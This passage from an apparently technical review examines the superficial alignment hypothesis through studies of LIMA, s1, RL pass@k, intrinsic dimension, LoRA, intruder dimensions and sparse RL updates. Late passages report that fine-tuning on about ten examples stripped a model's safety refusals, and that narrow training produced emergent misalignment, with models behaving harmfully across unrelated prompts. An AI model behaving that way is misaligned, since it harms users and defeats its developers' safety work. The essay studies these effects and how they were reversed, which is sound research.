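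If the hypothesis is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training LIMA from the 65B version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens, without RL. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and wrote most of the others themselves in a consistent, helpful tone. In April 2023, they showed crowd workers LIMA's answer to each of 300 new prompts beside another model's answer and asked which was better, if either. The workers rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46%, Google's Bard's 58%, and 65% for DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RL.

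These competing models are long out of date. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more useful today because both models started from the same LLaMA model. Alpaca was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, yet the workers still tended to prefer LIMA. In a smaller experiment with a 7B model, more varied prompts and better responses improved the results, whereas adding more data of the same kind did little. When given 20 prompts unlike any in its training set, LIMA answered 45% excellently and failed on 20%.

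These results are strong evidence that LLaMA already had the factual knowledge it used, because a thousand forum answers and how-to articles can't contain the facts needed to answer 300 unrelated questions. The evidence is weaker for skills, because some can be taught in very little text. The rule for long multiplication fits in a paragraph, and a model that learned it from a few examples would have gained something new. The test also favoured the hypothesis, since people who compare chat answers reward a good format, which is what the hypothesis says tuning teaches.

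### Agreement word by word

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models token by token. They had the tuned model answer a question, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

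Over 1,000 prompts, the 7B base version of Llama 2 ranked 77.7% of the tokens in its chat version's answers as the most likely next token, and 92.2% among the three most likely. In two other pairs of 7B models, more than 92% of the tokens were also in the base model's top three. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words such as "However", "cannot", "Here" and "Thank". In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the base model would also have chosen "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length. The base and tuned models disagreed most in the first few tokens of an answer and less after that.

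In this comparison, however, the base model is given everything the tuned model has written so far, so it may predict "Chihuahua" after "Thank you for asking! The" and yet never begin an answer that way. A few changed tokens can also decide the whole reply, since most models will complete a refusal that starts with "I cannot". Much of any text is predictable, so two unrelated models would agree on many tokens, and 77.7% is hard to interpret without knowing how many. The result also depends on the kind of tuning. In the study by Huan and colleagues, the SFT model departed from its base model's choices far more often than the RL model did.

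Their second experiment avoids most of these problems because it does not change the weights. Lin and colleagues put the same text of about 1,000 tokens before every question. It describes a helpful assistant and gives three sample questions with answers in the polite, itemised style of a chatbot. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored their safety. The Llama 2 7B base model averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with plain sample answers and 4.33 with chatbot-style ones. Its RL-tuned chat version scored 4.47. Stronger base models scored higher with the prompt than their tuned versions did, 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral 7B and 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama 2 70B.

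Three sample answers, one of them about renewable energy, can't teach a model the answers to a thousand other questions, so the base models evidently already had most of the knowledge these replies needed. But another chatbot scored the chat answers, and Lin and colleagues found that the open models they tested were weak at maths and coding, with or without the prompt. They say such tasks may still need tuning.

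### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Two years later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach on difficult reasoning in *s1*. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths and science, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They removed every question that either of two Qwen models could already answer, chose 1,000 of the remainder for difficulty and variety, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them in 26 minutes. The model's score rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. On AIME 2024, an American school competition with 30 problems, it rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15.

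Some of the gain needed no training data. When the tuned model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers added "Wait", and the model went on checking its work. This raised the AIME score to 56.7%. A grader judged only 53.6% of the reasoning samples in the training data correct, so the samples probably taught the model to reason at length rather than teaching it new theorems.

*LIMO: Less is more for reasoning* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites both LIMO and s1 as evidence that tuning needs very little data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion from s1 that "reasoning capability is latent in pretrained weights".

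The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was already instruction-tuned, so some of the reasoning ability may come from that earlier tuning. The choice of examples also mattered. Choosing a thousand at random, or for length or variety alone, gave AIME scores about 30% lower on average. A version of Qwen that DeepSeek tuned on 800,000 examples of reasoning from its R1 model scored 72.6% on AIME, well above s1. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a thousand examples could match that score.

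### What a base model can do in many attempts

If reasoning is latent in a base model, the model should sometimes reason correctly without any tuning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked this by letting base models try each problem up to 1,024 times and comparing them with versions tuned by RL. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will usually fail at $k=1$, but has a 92% chance of passing at $k=256$. To reduce noise they recorded $n$ attempts per problem, of which $c_i$ were correct for problem $i$, and computed

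$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_i\left[1 - \binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the record include no correct one.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B before and during RL. The researchers trained the model on problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Problems solved (%) | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
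|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 RL steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| After 300 RL steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 RL steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

RL nearly tripled the model's first-attempt success on Omni-MATH but did not increase the number of problems it could solve given enough attempts, and that number fell as training went on. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, in coding and in problems with pictures. On AIME 2024, another version of Qwen2.5-7B could solve 19 problems after RL, while the base model could solve those 19 and four more. They conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits what it can solve.

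Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random 1,024 times per problem would produce the right answer at least once for about 64% of problems. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the base model could sometimes get right without showing any reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Luck is less of a concern for the coding results, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. In a sample of 50 coding problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the RL model solved.

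Their broader claim, that every line of reasoning in the RL models already exists in the base models, has weaker support. It rests partly on a check, run on only two problems, that the base model assigns high probability to the RL model's solutions. The base model's accuracy also isn't a strict upper limit. After 150 steps, the RL model did slightly better than the base model on MATH500 even with 256 attempts, and a different RL method beat the base model by 0.6 points on Omni-MATH. These gaps are small enough to be noise, but so are some of the gaps in the base model's favor.

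They also tested a 7B model that DeepSeek had tuned by SFT on R1's reasoning, and it beat its base model at every number of attempts. Training on a stronger model's solutions can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve. s1 also learned from a stronger model, so its gains can't all count as latent ability.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion about RL in its title. Yue and colleagues tested the RL methods of early 2025, and they acknowledge that better exploration or much longer training might let a model surpass its base model.

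The declines in the table are as important as the gains for judging what tuning keeps. After 450 steps, the RL model solved 63.9% of the Omni-MATH problems in 256 attempts, against 69.1% for the base model, although its first-attempt results had improved on everything. Raising the randomness of the RL model's output to match the base model's recovered only part of the difference, so less varied answers don't fully explain the loss.

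### Abilities that keep improving with more data

If tuning only taught format, a few examples would be enough and further examples would add little. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by tuning base models from the Llama and Mistral families on between 100 and 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and multi-hop questions, which require combining two facts. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$,

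$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

so that every doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by the same factor. That can't go on for ever, because accuracy stops at 100%, but it hadn't levelled off within their range.

They also tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's thousand examples and, separately, on a thousand examples of each task. The LIMA version scored 14.7% on GSM8K and the version tuned on maths scored 46.5%. On multi-hop questions, the LIMA version scored 21% and the version tuned on that task scored 36%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the maths problems, using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24% of the time. Preference scores are therefore poor evidence that tuning has brought out an ability, because the judge usually preferred the politer answers even though more of them were wrong.

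Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the remaining mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500 maths examples. They take this to show that a model doesn't learn all its capabilities in pretraining. The results of Yue and colleagues suggest another explanation. A base model that solves a third of the MATH500 problems on the first attempt and nearly all of them within 256 attempts could improve a great deal just by succeeding more consistently. More data may make it more consistent without teaching it a new skill, and the power law can't distinguish the two explanations.

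Their experiment with new facts is harder to explain as fine-tuning bringing out knowledge the model already had. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. Tuning on those events raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to 65% on direct questions, but only from 12% to 37% on questions that needed a further step of reasoning. So fine-tuning can add facts, but here it added about as many as the dataset contained, which fits the argument that LIMA's small dataset couldn't have supplied the model's general knowledge.

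Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. At each position a language model ends up with a vector of activations $h = f(x)$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to give every possible next token a score. Chen and colleagues froze the base model's layers $f_b$ and trained only an addition $\Delta W$ to its last matrix, so that

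$$(W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x)$$

gave probabilities as close as possible to the tuned model's. The new matrix can favour different words, but it has to work with what the base model has already computed. They call whatever it recovers *superficial knowledge*.

| Score (%) | Base model | Base model with new last matrix | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
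| Truthful, informative answers, 7B | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| Truthful, informative answers, 13B | 23 | 55 | 71 |

Chen and colleagues found that, on average, the new matrix recovered 58% of the gain in maths, 78% of the gain in truthfulness, and all of the gain in avoiding unsafe and toxic answers. In one maths example, it gave the base model the tuned model's orderly layout and the right intermediate sums ($204, $160 and $330), but the model added them up to $894 instead of $694. They say the remaining gap probably reflects the tuned model's better ability to reason and use context.

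The unexplained 42% in maths may also reflect how narrow the method is. Tuning could switch on an existing skill through a small change in the middle of the network, where the last matrix can't imitate it. So 42% is probably too high an estimate of how much tuning taught these models.

### Measuring tuning in bits

Both sides of this argument use words such as "knowledge" and "small" without fixing what they mean. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a length. A task $T$ consists of a range of inputs, such as school maths problems, and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at performance $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$:

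$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

A program that solved 70% of school maths problems from scratch would be very long, because it would have to contain enough English and arithmetic to do so. If the program can use a pretrained model with weights $\theta$, and the weights don't count towards its length, it only has to contain whatever makes the model do the task. The length of the shortest program is $C(T_\delta)$ without the model and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ with it. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many tasks with a high $C(T_\delta)$, a good pretrained model makes $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ small.

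No procedure can compute these minimum lengths, but any working program gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote several kinds of Python program and counted the bits in each. Some contain a prompt with a few worked examples, like the one Lin and colleagues used, and leave the weights alone. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering, as LIMA and s1 did. Others add a small set of trained weights, such as a LoRA adapter, to the model. Researchers had treated prompting, small datasets and small weight changes as separate arguments for the hypothesis, but here all three are ways to write a short program and can be compared by length.

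The count depends on how the program stores its contents. Most of the programs use 16 bits for each trained weight. Text takes less space, because the program stores it compressed and uses the pretrained model to unpack it. A token that the model gave probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an example that the model predicts well takes almost no space and an improbable one takes a lot. The length therefore roughly measures how much information the program adds to what the model could already predict.

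Very short programs were enough for good results. The three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without any help, but a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32B Olmo 3 to 72.2%. If this was a prompting program, as the shortest ones mostly were, its code took 3,704 bits and its examples only about 80 bytes. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7B Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Prompts did best among the shortest programs, training examples in the middle range, and trained weights only among the longest.

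Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this framework to answer the critics. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance, but program length is always measured relative to a target performance, and a higher target can require a far longer program. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and none of the much longer programs did substantially better. Chen and colleagues retrained only the last matrix, which gives long programs that perform poorly, so their method is a bad way to find out how little a model needs.

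With the same methods, the 7B Olmo 3 reached at most 1.1% on GSM8K with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining, so the short programs depend on what the model learned in pretraining. Post-training (the instruction tuning and RL that follow pretraining) made the programs even shorter, and lengthening them beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved the post-trained models. Part of post-training's effect may come from familiarity with the benchmarks, since the post-training data included material from GSM8K's training set and exercises modelled on IFEval.

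Some results fit less well with the idea that tuning only brings out knowledge the model already has. The 3B SmolLM3 reached at most 58.4% on GSM8K from its pretrained state, even in runs that retrained all its weights on a large set of maths problems. After its developers' post-training it reached 82.8%, so post-training had raised the limit as well as making it easier to reach. The pretrained SmolLM3 also needed a program of $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits to reach its own best score. That is about the size of its 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, because the best program the researchers found contained a complete new copy of the model. A program could in principle have reached the same score by storing the training set, which takes only about $3 \times 10^7$ bits, and tuning the model on it. The larger figure therefore probably reflects the programs and settings the researchers tried more than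 it reflects the model.

The hypothesis requires $C(T_\delta)$, the length without a model, to be large. This is plausible for maths and translation, but it remains an assumption because nobody can measure $C(T_\delta)$.

### Damage from a small dataset

All these experiments measure how much a model needs to be told before it shows an ability, but not what happens to its other abilities during fine-tuning. The size of a dataset limits what fine-tuning can add to a model but not what it can destroy, since even a one-line program could erase every ability by setting all the weights to zero.

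LIMA fine-tuned the 65-billion-weight LLaMA on a thousand examples in batches of 32 and kept a version from between the fifth and tenth pass through the data. By then, training had made about 160 to 310 updates, each of which could change any of the weights. We can't tell from the number of examples how much of its French or programming ability LLaMA kept.

Fine-tuning on small datasets hasn't always been harmless in tests. Harmon and colleagues found that the 7B version of s1.1, the follow-up to s1, lost some of its parent's correct answers, though fresh guessing could account for more than half of the loss. Lin and colleagues give an example that proves little by itself because it is a single question. With their prompt, the Mistral 7B base model correctly said that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the instruction-tuned version said it hadn't.

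Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undid a model's refusals of harmful requests. When they attached their own separately trained last matrix to a model that had lost its refusals this way, the model regained 88% of the effect of the safety training, with no loss of accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The safety training was a small change that was easy to add and to remove, and the model kept its general knowledge throughout.

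## How much the weights change

Since the size of the dataset doesn't limit the damage, researchers have also measured how much the weights change. A small change is weaker evidence that the model keeps most of its abilities than it might seem, partly because "small" can mean several things. Fine-tuning may adjust only a few numbers, move every weight by a tiny amount, leave most weights exactly as they were, or push the weights in only a few directions. A change that is small by one of these measures can be large by another.

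### Tuning with a few hundred numbers

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all $D$ weights of a model separately. They kept the pretrained weights $\theta_0^D$ fixed and trained a much shorter list of $d$ numbers, $\theta^d$, which a random projection $P$ spreads over all the weights:

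$$\theta^D = \theta_0^D + P(\theta^d).$$

In this method, training adjusts only $d$ numbers rather than individual weights. Changing one of these numbers shifts all the weights at once, some up and some down, in proportions that the researchers draw at random before training and never change. When all $d$ numbers are zero, the model is the pretrained one.

The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is the smallest number of sliders that gives a satisfactory result, defined here as 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. If a model reaches 85% when training adjusts all its weights, the threshold is 76.5%. Each model was trained many times, with between 10 and 10,000 sliders, to find the smallest number that passed. The threshold is lenient because guessing already scores 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task. In this example, a model passes with about three quarters of the improvement over guessing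 that ordinary fine-tuning gives.

The table gives their lowest estimates for two such tasks and four early language models. These models are very small by current standards. RoBERTa-Large, for example, has 355 million parameters.

| Adjustable numbers needed | Do two sentences mean the same? (3,700 training examples) | Are two questions the same? (363,000 training examples) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
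| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The 207 numbers for RoBERTa-Large take up less than a kilobyte, so the pretrained model needs very little extra information to do the task, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues later found in their work on program length. Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks after every 10,000 updates. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily throughout pretraining, although the training text was unrelated to those tasks. Harder tasks needed more numbers at every stage.

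Across more than a dozen pretrained models, the intrinsic dimension of the sentence task fell as the number of parameters rose, so larger models needed fewer trained numbers. The researchers didn't have the resources to train one kind of model at many sizes, so the models also differed in their data and training methods, which affect intrinsic dimension too. For example, RoBERTa-Base needed fewer numbers than the larger BERT-Large on both tasks.

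These results give one good reason to think that fine-tuning could preserve the model's other abilities. If 207 randomly chosen sliders are enough to reach a good solution, good solutions must be very common near the pretrained weights. The task constrains roughly a couple of hundred dimensions of the weights and leaves the other 355 million free. A training method could use that freedom to protect other abilities, such as French or arithmetic.

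However, nothing forces ordinary fine-tuning to stay within such a small space, and Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had proved that it does. Each of the 207 dimensions also affects every weight, so a change confined to them can still alter all 355 million weights. The researchers tested the models only on the task being learned, so their scores don't show how fine-tuning affected the models' other abilities.

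### Low-rank adaptation

The most widely used method of tuning with few numbers is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, based on the same idea. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which multiplies a list of activations $x$ to produce a new list. LoRA freezes a pretrained matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin ones, which are all that training can change:

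$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

When $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The *rank* $r$ is the number of independent directions in which adding $BA$ can change the matrix's output. $B$ starts at zero, so the model starts out identical to the base model. In practice, a fixed factor $\alpha/r$ scales $BA$.

A typical weight matrix in a model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning adjusts all $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096 = 16{,}777{,}216$ of its weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains $4{,}096 \times 8$ numbers in $B$ and the same number in $A$, for a total of 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

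Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. With 4.7 million trained parameters, it scored 73.4% on turning questions into database queries, against 73.8% for full fine-tuning, and 91.7% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, against 89.5%. Rank 1 did nearly as well as rank 64 when they adapted at least two of the matrices in each layer. They don't expect a small rank to be enough for every task, and give as an example a task in a language absent from the pretraining data.

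The tuned matrix outputs $W_0x + BAx$, where $BAx$ is always a linear combination of the $r$ columns of $B$. For the same input, a rank-8 update to a matrix of this size therefore changes the output in at most 8 independent directions and leaves the other 4,088 unchanged. But the next layer receives a changed input and can spread the change in any direction. Low rank doesn't limit the size of the effect either. A rank-1 change that pushed hard enough towards the word "the" on every input would make the model write only that word.

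Freezing $W_0$ doesn't guarantee that the tuned model keeps the base model's abilities, because the tuned model computes with $W_0 + BA$ and its users have no access to $W_0$ alone. A developer who stores $A$ and $B$ separately can still remove them and recover the base model with all its abilities.

Hu and colleagues also compared the directions of the change with those of the original weights, using one matrix from the middle of GPT-3. They measured size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The original matrix had size 61.95 and a rank-4 change had size 6.91. The original matrix had a size of only 0.32 along the directions that the change used, compared with 21.67 along its own four strongest directions and 0.02 along random directions. Hu and colleagues conclude that LoRA amplifies features that the model learned in pretraining but didn't emphasise,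 by a factor of more than 21.

The comparison with random directions supports this, since 0.32 is 16 times what chance would give. But if a change is 21 times as large as what was there before, one could also describe it as mostly new, with a slight overlap with the old. Later work on the same question tends to support the second description.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared the two methods on Llama 2 7B. They trained some versions on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages, and others on question-and-answer pairs about code or maths. To measure forgetting, they averaged each model's scores on three multiple-choice tests covering everyday situations, ambiguous pronouns and school science. The table shows their results after 20 billion tokens.

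| Score (%) | Writing code, after training on code | General tests, after training on code | School maths, after training on maths | General tests, after training on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2 | 63.5 | 15.8 | 63.7 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6 | 62.6 | 16.3 | 62.7 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4 | 61.7 | 20.2 | 61.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.3 | 54.5 | 29.3 | 61.8 |

On code, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning at every rank. Part of the explanation is that the rank-16 model kept its other abilities while learning hardly anything. It scored 14.3% on writing code after the first 250 million tokens and 16.2% at the end. On maths, full fine-tuning learned far more than rank-256 LoRA and forgot no more. Biderman and colleagues point out that the maths data consists largely of English sentences, which probably helped the model keep its ability with ordinary language.

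LoRA compares best with full fine-tuning when the training data is questions and answers about code. After four passes through the data, the rank-256 model scored 49.8% on writing code and 63.1% on the general tests, while the fully tuned model scored 47.0% and 51.2%. The fully tuned model got much worse with more passes, and after 16 it scored 41.4% on the general tests, not far above the roughly 33% expected from random guessing. These tests compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options and don't ask it to write anything, so this collapse can't be due to badly formatted answers, unlike those that Harmon and colleagues studied. The model may still have encoded the right answers, but its preferences between the options had become almost useless.

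Training on a varied dataset did much less harm. After two passes over a broad mixture of conversations, maths, science and code, the fully tuned model scored 66.0% on the general tests, slightly better than any LoRA model. It fell behind only with longer training.

Biderman and colleagues chose the learning rate at which each method learned best. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) objects that this choice determines the result, because full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate also learns less and forgets less. In tests on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, its researchers reproduced the earlier finding when they used a single learning rate per method. When they varied the rate, they could always find a fully tuned model that beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. They also used the optimizer that GPT-2 was pretrained with (an optimizer is the rule that turns errors into weight updates).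 If this holds for larger models, LoRA protects a model mainly by making large weight changes difficult, and developers can get that protection in other ways.

Full fine-tuning doesn't seem to produce low-rank changes by itself. For one matrix of the code model, Biderman and colleagues needed more than 1,500 of the 4,096 possible directions to account for 90% of the change. Even the shortest training run produced a change whose rank was 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter. They warn that the rank of a change may be much higher than the task requires, and they show that adding random noise to a matrix has a similar effect on its rank. Abro and Tahir's repair also suggests that the rank is higher than the task requires, since the model kept the new skill after losing the weak patterns.

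### New directions in the weights

If a low-rank change did no more than strengthen what was already in the matrix, one would expect the tuned matrix to have roughly the same main directions as the original. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, checked this with singular value decomposition, the technique behind Abro and Tahir's repair, but applied it to the whole matrix before and after tuning. Each pattern has a strength $\sigma_i$ and a pair of directions, or singular vectors, $u_i$ and $v_i$:

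$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

They call a singular vector $y_j$ of the tuned matrix an *intruder dimension* if it resembles none of the original singular vectors $x_i$, that is, if

$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon$$

for some threshold $\epsilon$. The cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. An intruder isn't a direction that the model never used. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector that mixes all the old directions equally has a cosine of only $1/64$ with each of them. So an intruder may consist entirely of old material in a new combination.

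They examined RoBERTa models they had tuned on six classification tasks, the code and maths models from Biderman and colleagues, and some instruction-tuned LLaMA models. The LoRA models had many intruders among the ten strongest directions of their matrices. The fully tuned models had almost none, because full fine-tuning had only slightly adjusted the existing directions. Intruders were rarer at very high LoRA ranks, and a maths model tuned at rank 2,048 had none.

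Models with more intruders tended to forget more of their pretraining. When Shuttleworth and colleagues tuned RoBERTa with different learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the model's error on pretraining text was 0.97. For the Llama 2 models it was 0.59. The number of intruders was not significantly related to accuracy on the new task.

They then intervened. In each matrix they took the strongest intruder and multiplied its strength by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

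$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

In Llama 2 7B, tuned on maths with LoRA at rank 256, reducing the strongest intruders to 30% of their strength lowered accuracy by 0.1% and removed a third of the forgetting. Weakening an original direction of similar strength increased forgetting. This is good evidence that the intruders cause some of the forgetting and that the model can perform the new task without them at full strength. But like Abro and Tahir's repair, it doesn't show that the tuned model still had what it appeared to have lost.

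This is compatible with Abro and Tahir's result, even though they removed most of the damage by discarding weak patterns and keeping strong ones. Their method relies on the change having many weak patterns, and a change of rank 8 has at most eight patterns. When LoRA forces all the learning into a few directions, the damage has to be in those directions too.

Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even when both reach the same accuracy on the new task. It forgot more when they set the learning rate high. It also forgot more when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged the adapter into the weights after each one, since every task added its own intruders. So using LoRA doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its other abilities. At the same rank, a badly chosen learning rate or scaling factor can cause far more forgetting with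 equal accuracy on the new task.

### How many weights move in supervised and reinforcement learning

Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA performed clearly worse than full fine-tuning when the data ran to billions of tokens. In *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines tested the smaller datasets that developers use to turn a base model into an assistant. It tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates for each. On instruction-following and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and reached the same error. Low-rank LoRA kept pace at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on its rank, apparently because it had reached its capacity. LoRA worked much better when the company adapted the feed-forward block in every layer as well as the attention matrices, which were all that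 Hu and colleagues had adapted.

In reinforcement learning on maths problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information RL supplies. In SFT, the model learns from every token of an example answer, whereas in RL it learns only whether its own answer was right, which is at most one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. By the same count, the RL run behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 5.3 million attempts, supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

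This limits how much a model can learn about the task from the rewards, but not how far the weights move, since a long series of random updates can carry no information and still wreck a network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the weights of models before and after each stage of training. After RL, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had exactly the value they started with, depending on the model. After SFT, only 6% to 15% did. The training wasn't designed to keep weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL straight from the base model for more than 8,000 steps, 86.0% of the weights hadn't changed.

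The researchers suggest that this may be why RL preserves pretrained abilities better than SFT, as it did in the comparison by Huan and colleagues, but the evidence for that explanation is limited.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, so the 14% that changed amount to more than 90 billion. The researchers also found that RL updates, though sparse, have full rank, whereas a LoRA update has low rank and usually changes every weight in the matrices it adapts.

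Some of the weights that appear unchanged may also have moved too little to register. Thinking Machines notes that developers usually train with more precise numbers than they use to run the finished model. The common 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, so a weight that training shifted by a fraction of a percent can round back to its old value. In that case, the sparsity would mainly reflect RL making smaller updates than SFT. Smaller updates would still be a reason to expect less damage, but a different reason from RL working on a small, separate part of the network.

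### Small changes with wide effects

The clearest evidence that the size of a weight change is a poor measure of what a model keeps comes from models that turned harmful after narrow training. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model then behaved harmfully on prompts unrelated to code. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the rate of this behaviour was about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the later GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what developers and users want.

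*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts that Turner and colleagues (2025) got the same result by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports instead of code.

The effect does not require a large change to the weights either. According to the survey, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with only nine rank-1 LoRA adapters. On matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, nine such adapters would contain 73,728 trained numbers. Qwen's matrices are somewhat larger, but the total is still tiny compared with the model's 14 billion weights.

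The arithmetic of LoRA helps to explain how so little can do so much. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$, so the adapted matrix computes

$$W_0x + b\,(a \cdot x).$$

The adapter adds a multiple of the same vector $b$ whatever the prompt, and the input $x$ determines only the multiple, $a \cdot x$. If $a \cdot x$ is large for most text, not only for medical questions, the adapter pushes the model the same way across subjects. Soligo and colleagues found a direction of this kind in the activations by taking the average difference between misaligned and aligned behaviour. Adding it to the original chat model made up to 50% of its responses misaligned, and removing it from the misaligned model's activations removed the misalignment. Models they trained on different kinds of bad advice had nearly the same direction. In later work, the same group argues that models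 learn to be harmful on every subject because this is easier to learn than being harmful only about medicine.

These results mostly suggest that the model kept its abilities. The misaligned Qwen model wrote coherent answers more than 99% of the time. The original model could already produce harmful answers when pushed, so fine-tuning had made an existing behaviour the usual one, which Jain and colleagues call amplifying another ability. The researchers restored the good behaviour by removing a single direction, which would have been impossible if training had erased whatever produces it.

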